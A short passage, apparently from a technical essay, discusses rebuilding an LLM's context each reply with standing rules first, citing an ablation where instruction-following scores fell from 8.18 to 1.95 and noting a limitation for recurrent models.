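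An alternative to reminders is to rebuild the context for every reply, with the rules at the start and only the relevant history after them. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*. When they removed the part that keeps standing instructions, the score for following them fell from 8.18 to 1.95. Without this part, the system could leave an instruction out of the context altogether, so the drop does not measure fading. In a recurrent model, rules at the start of the context are the furthest from the request, so this method helps only if the rebuilt context is short.
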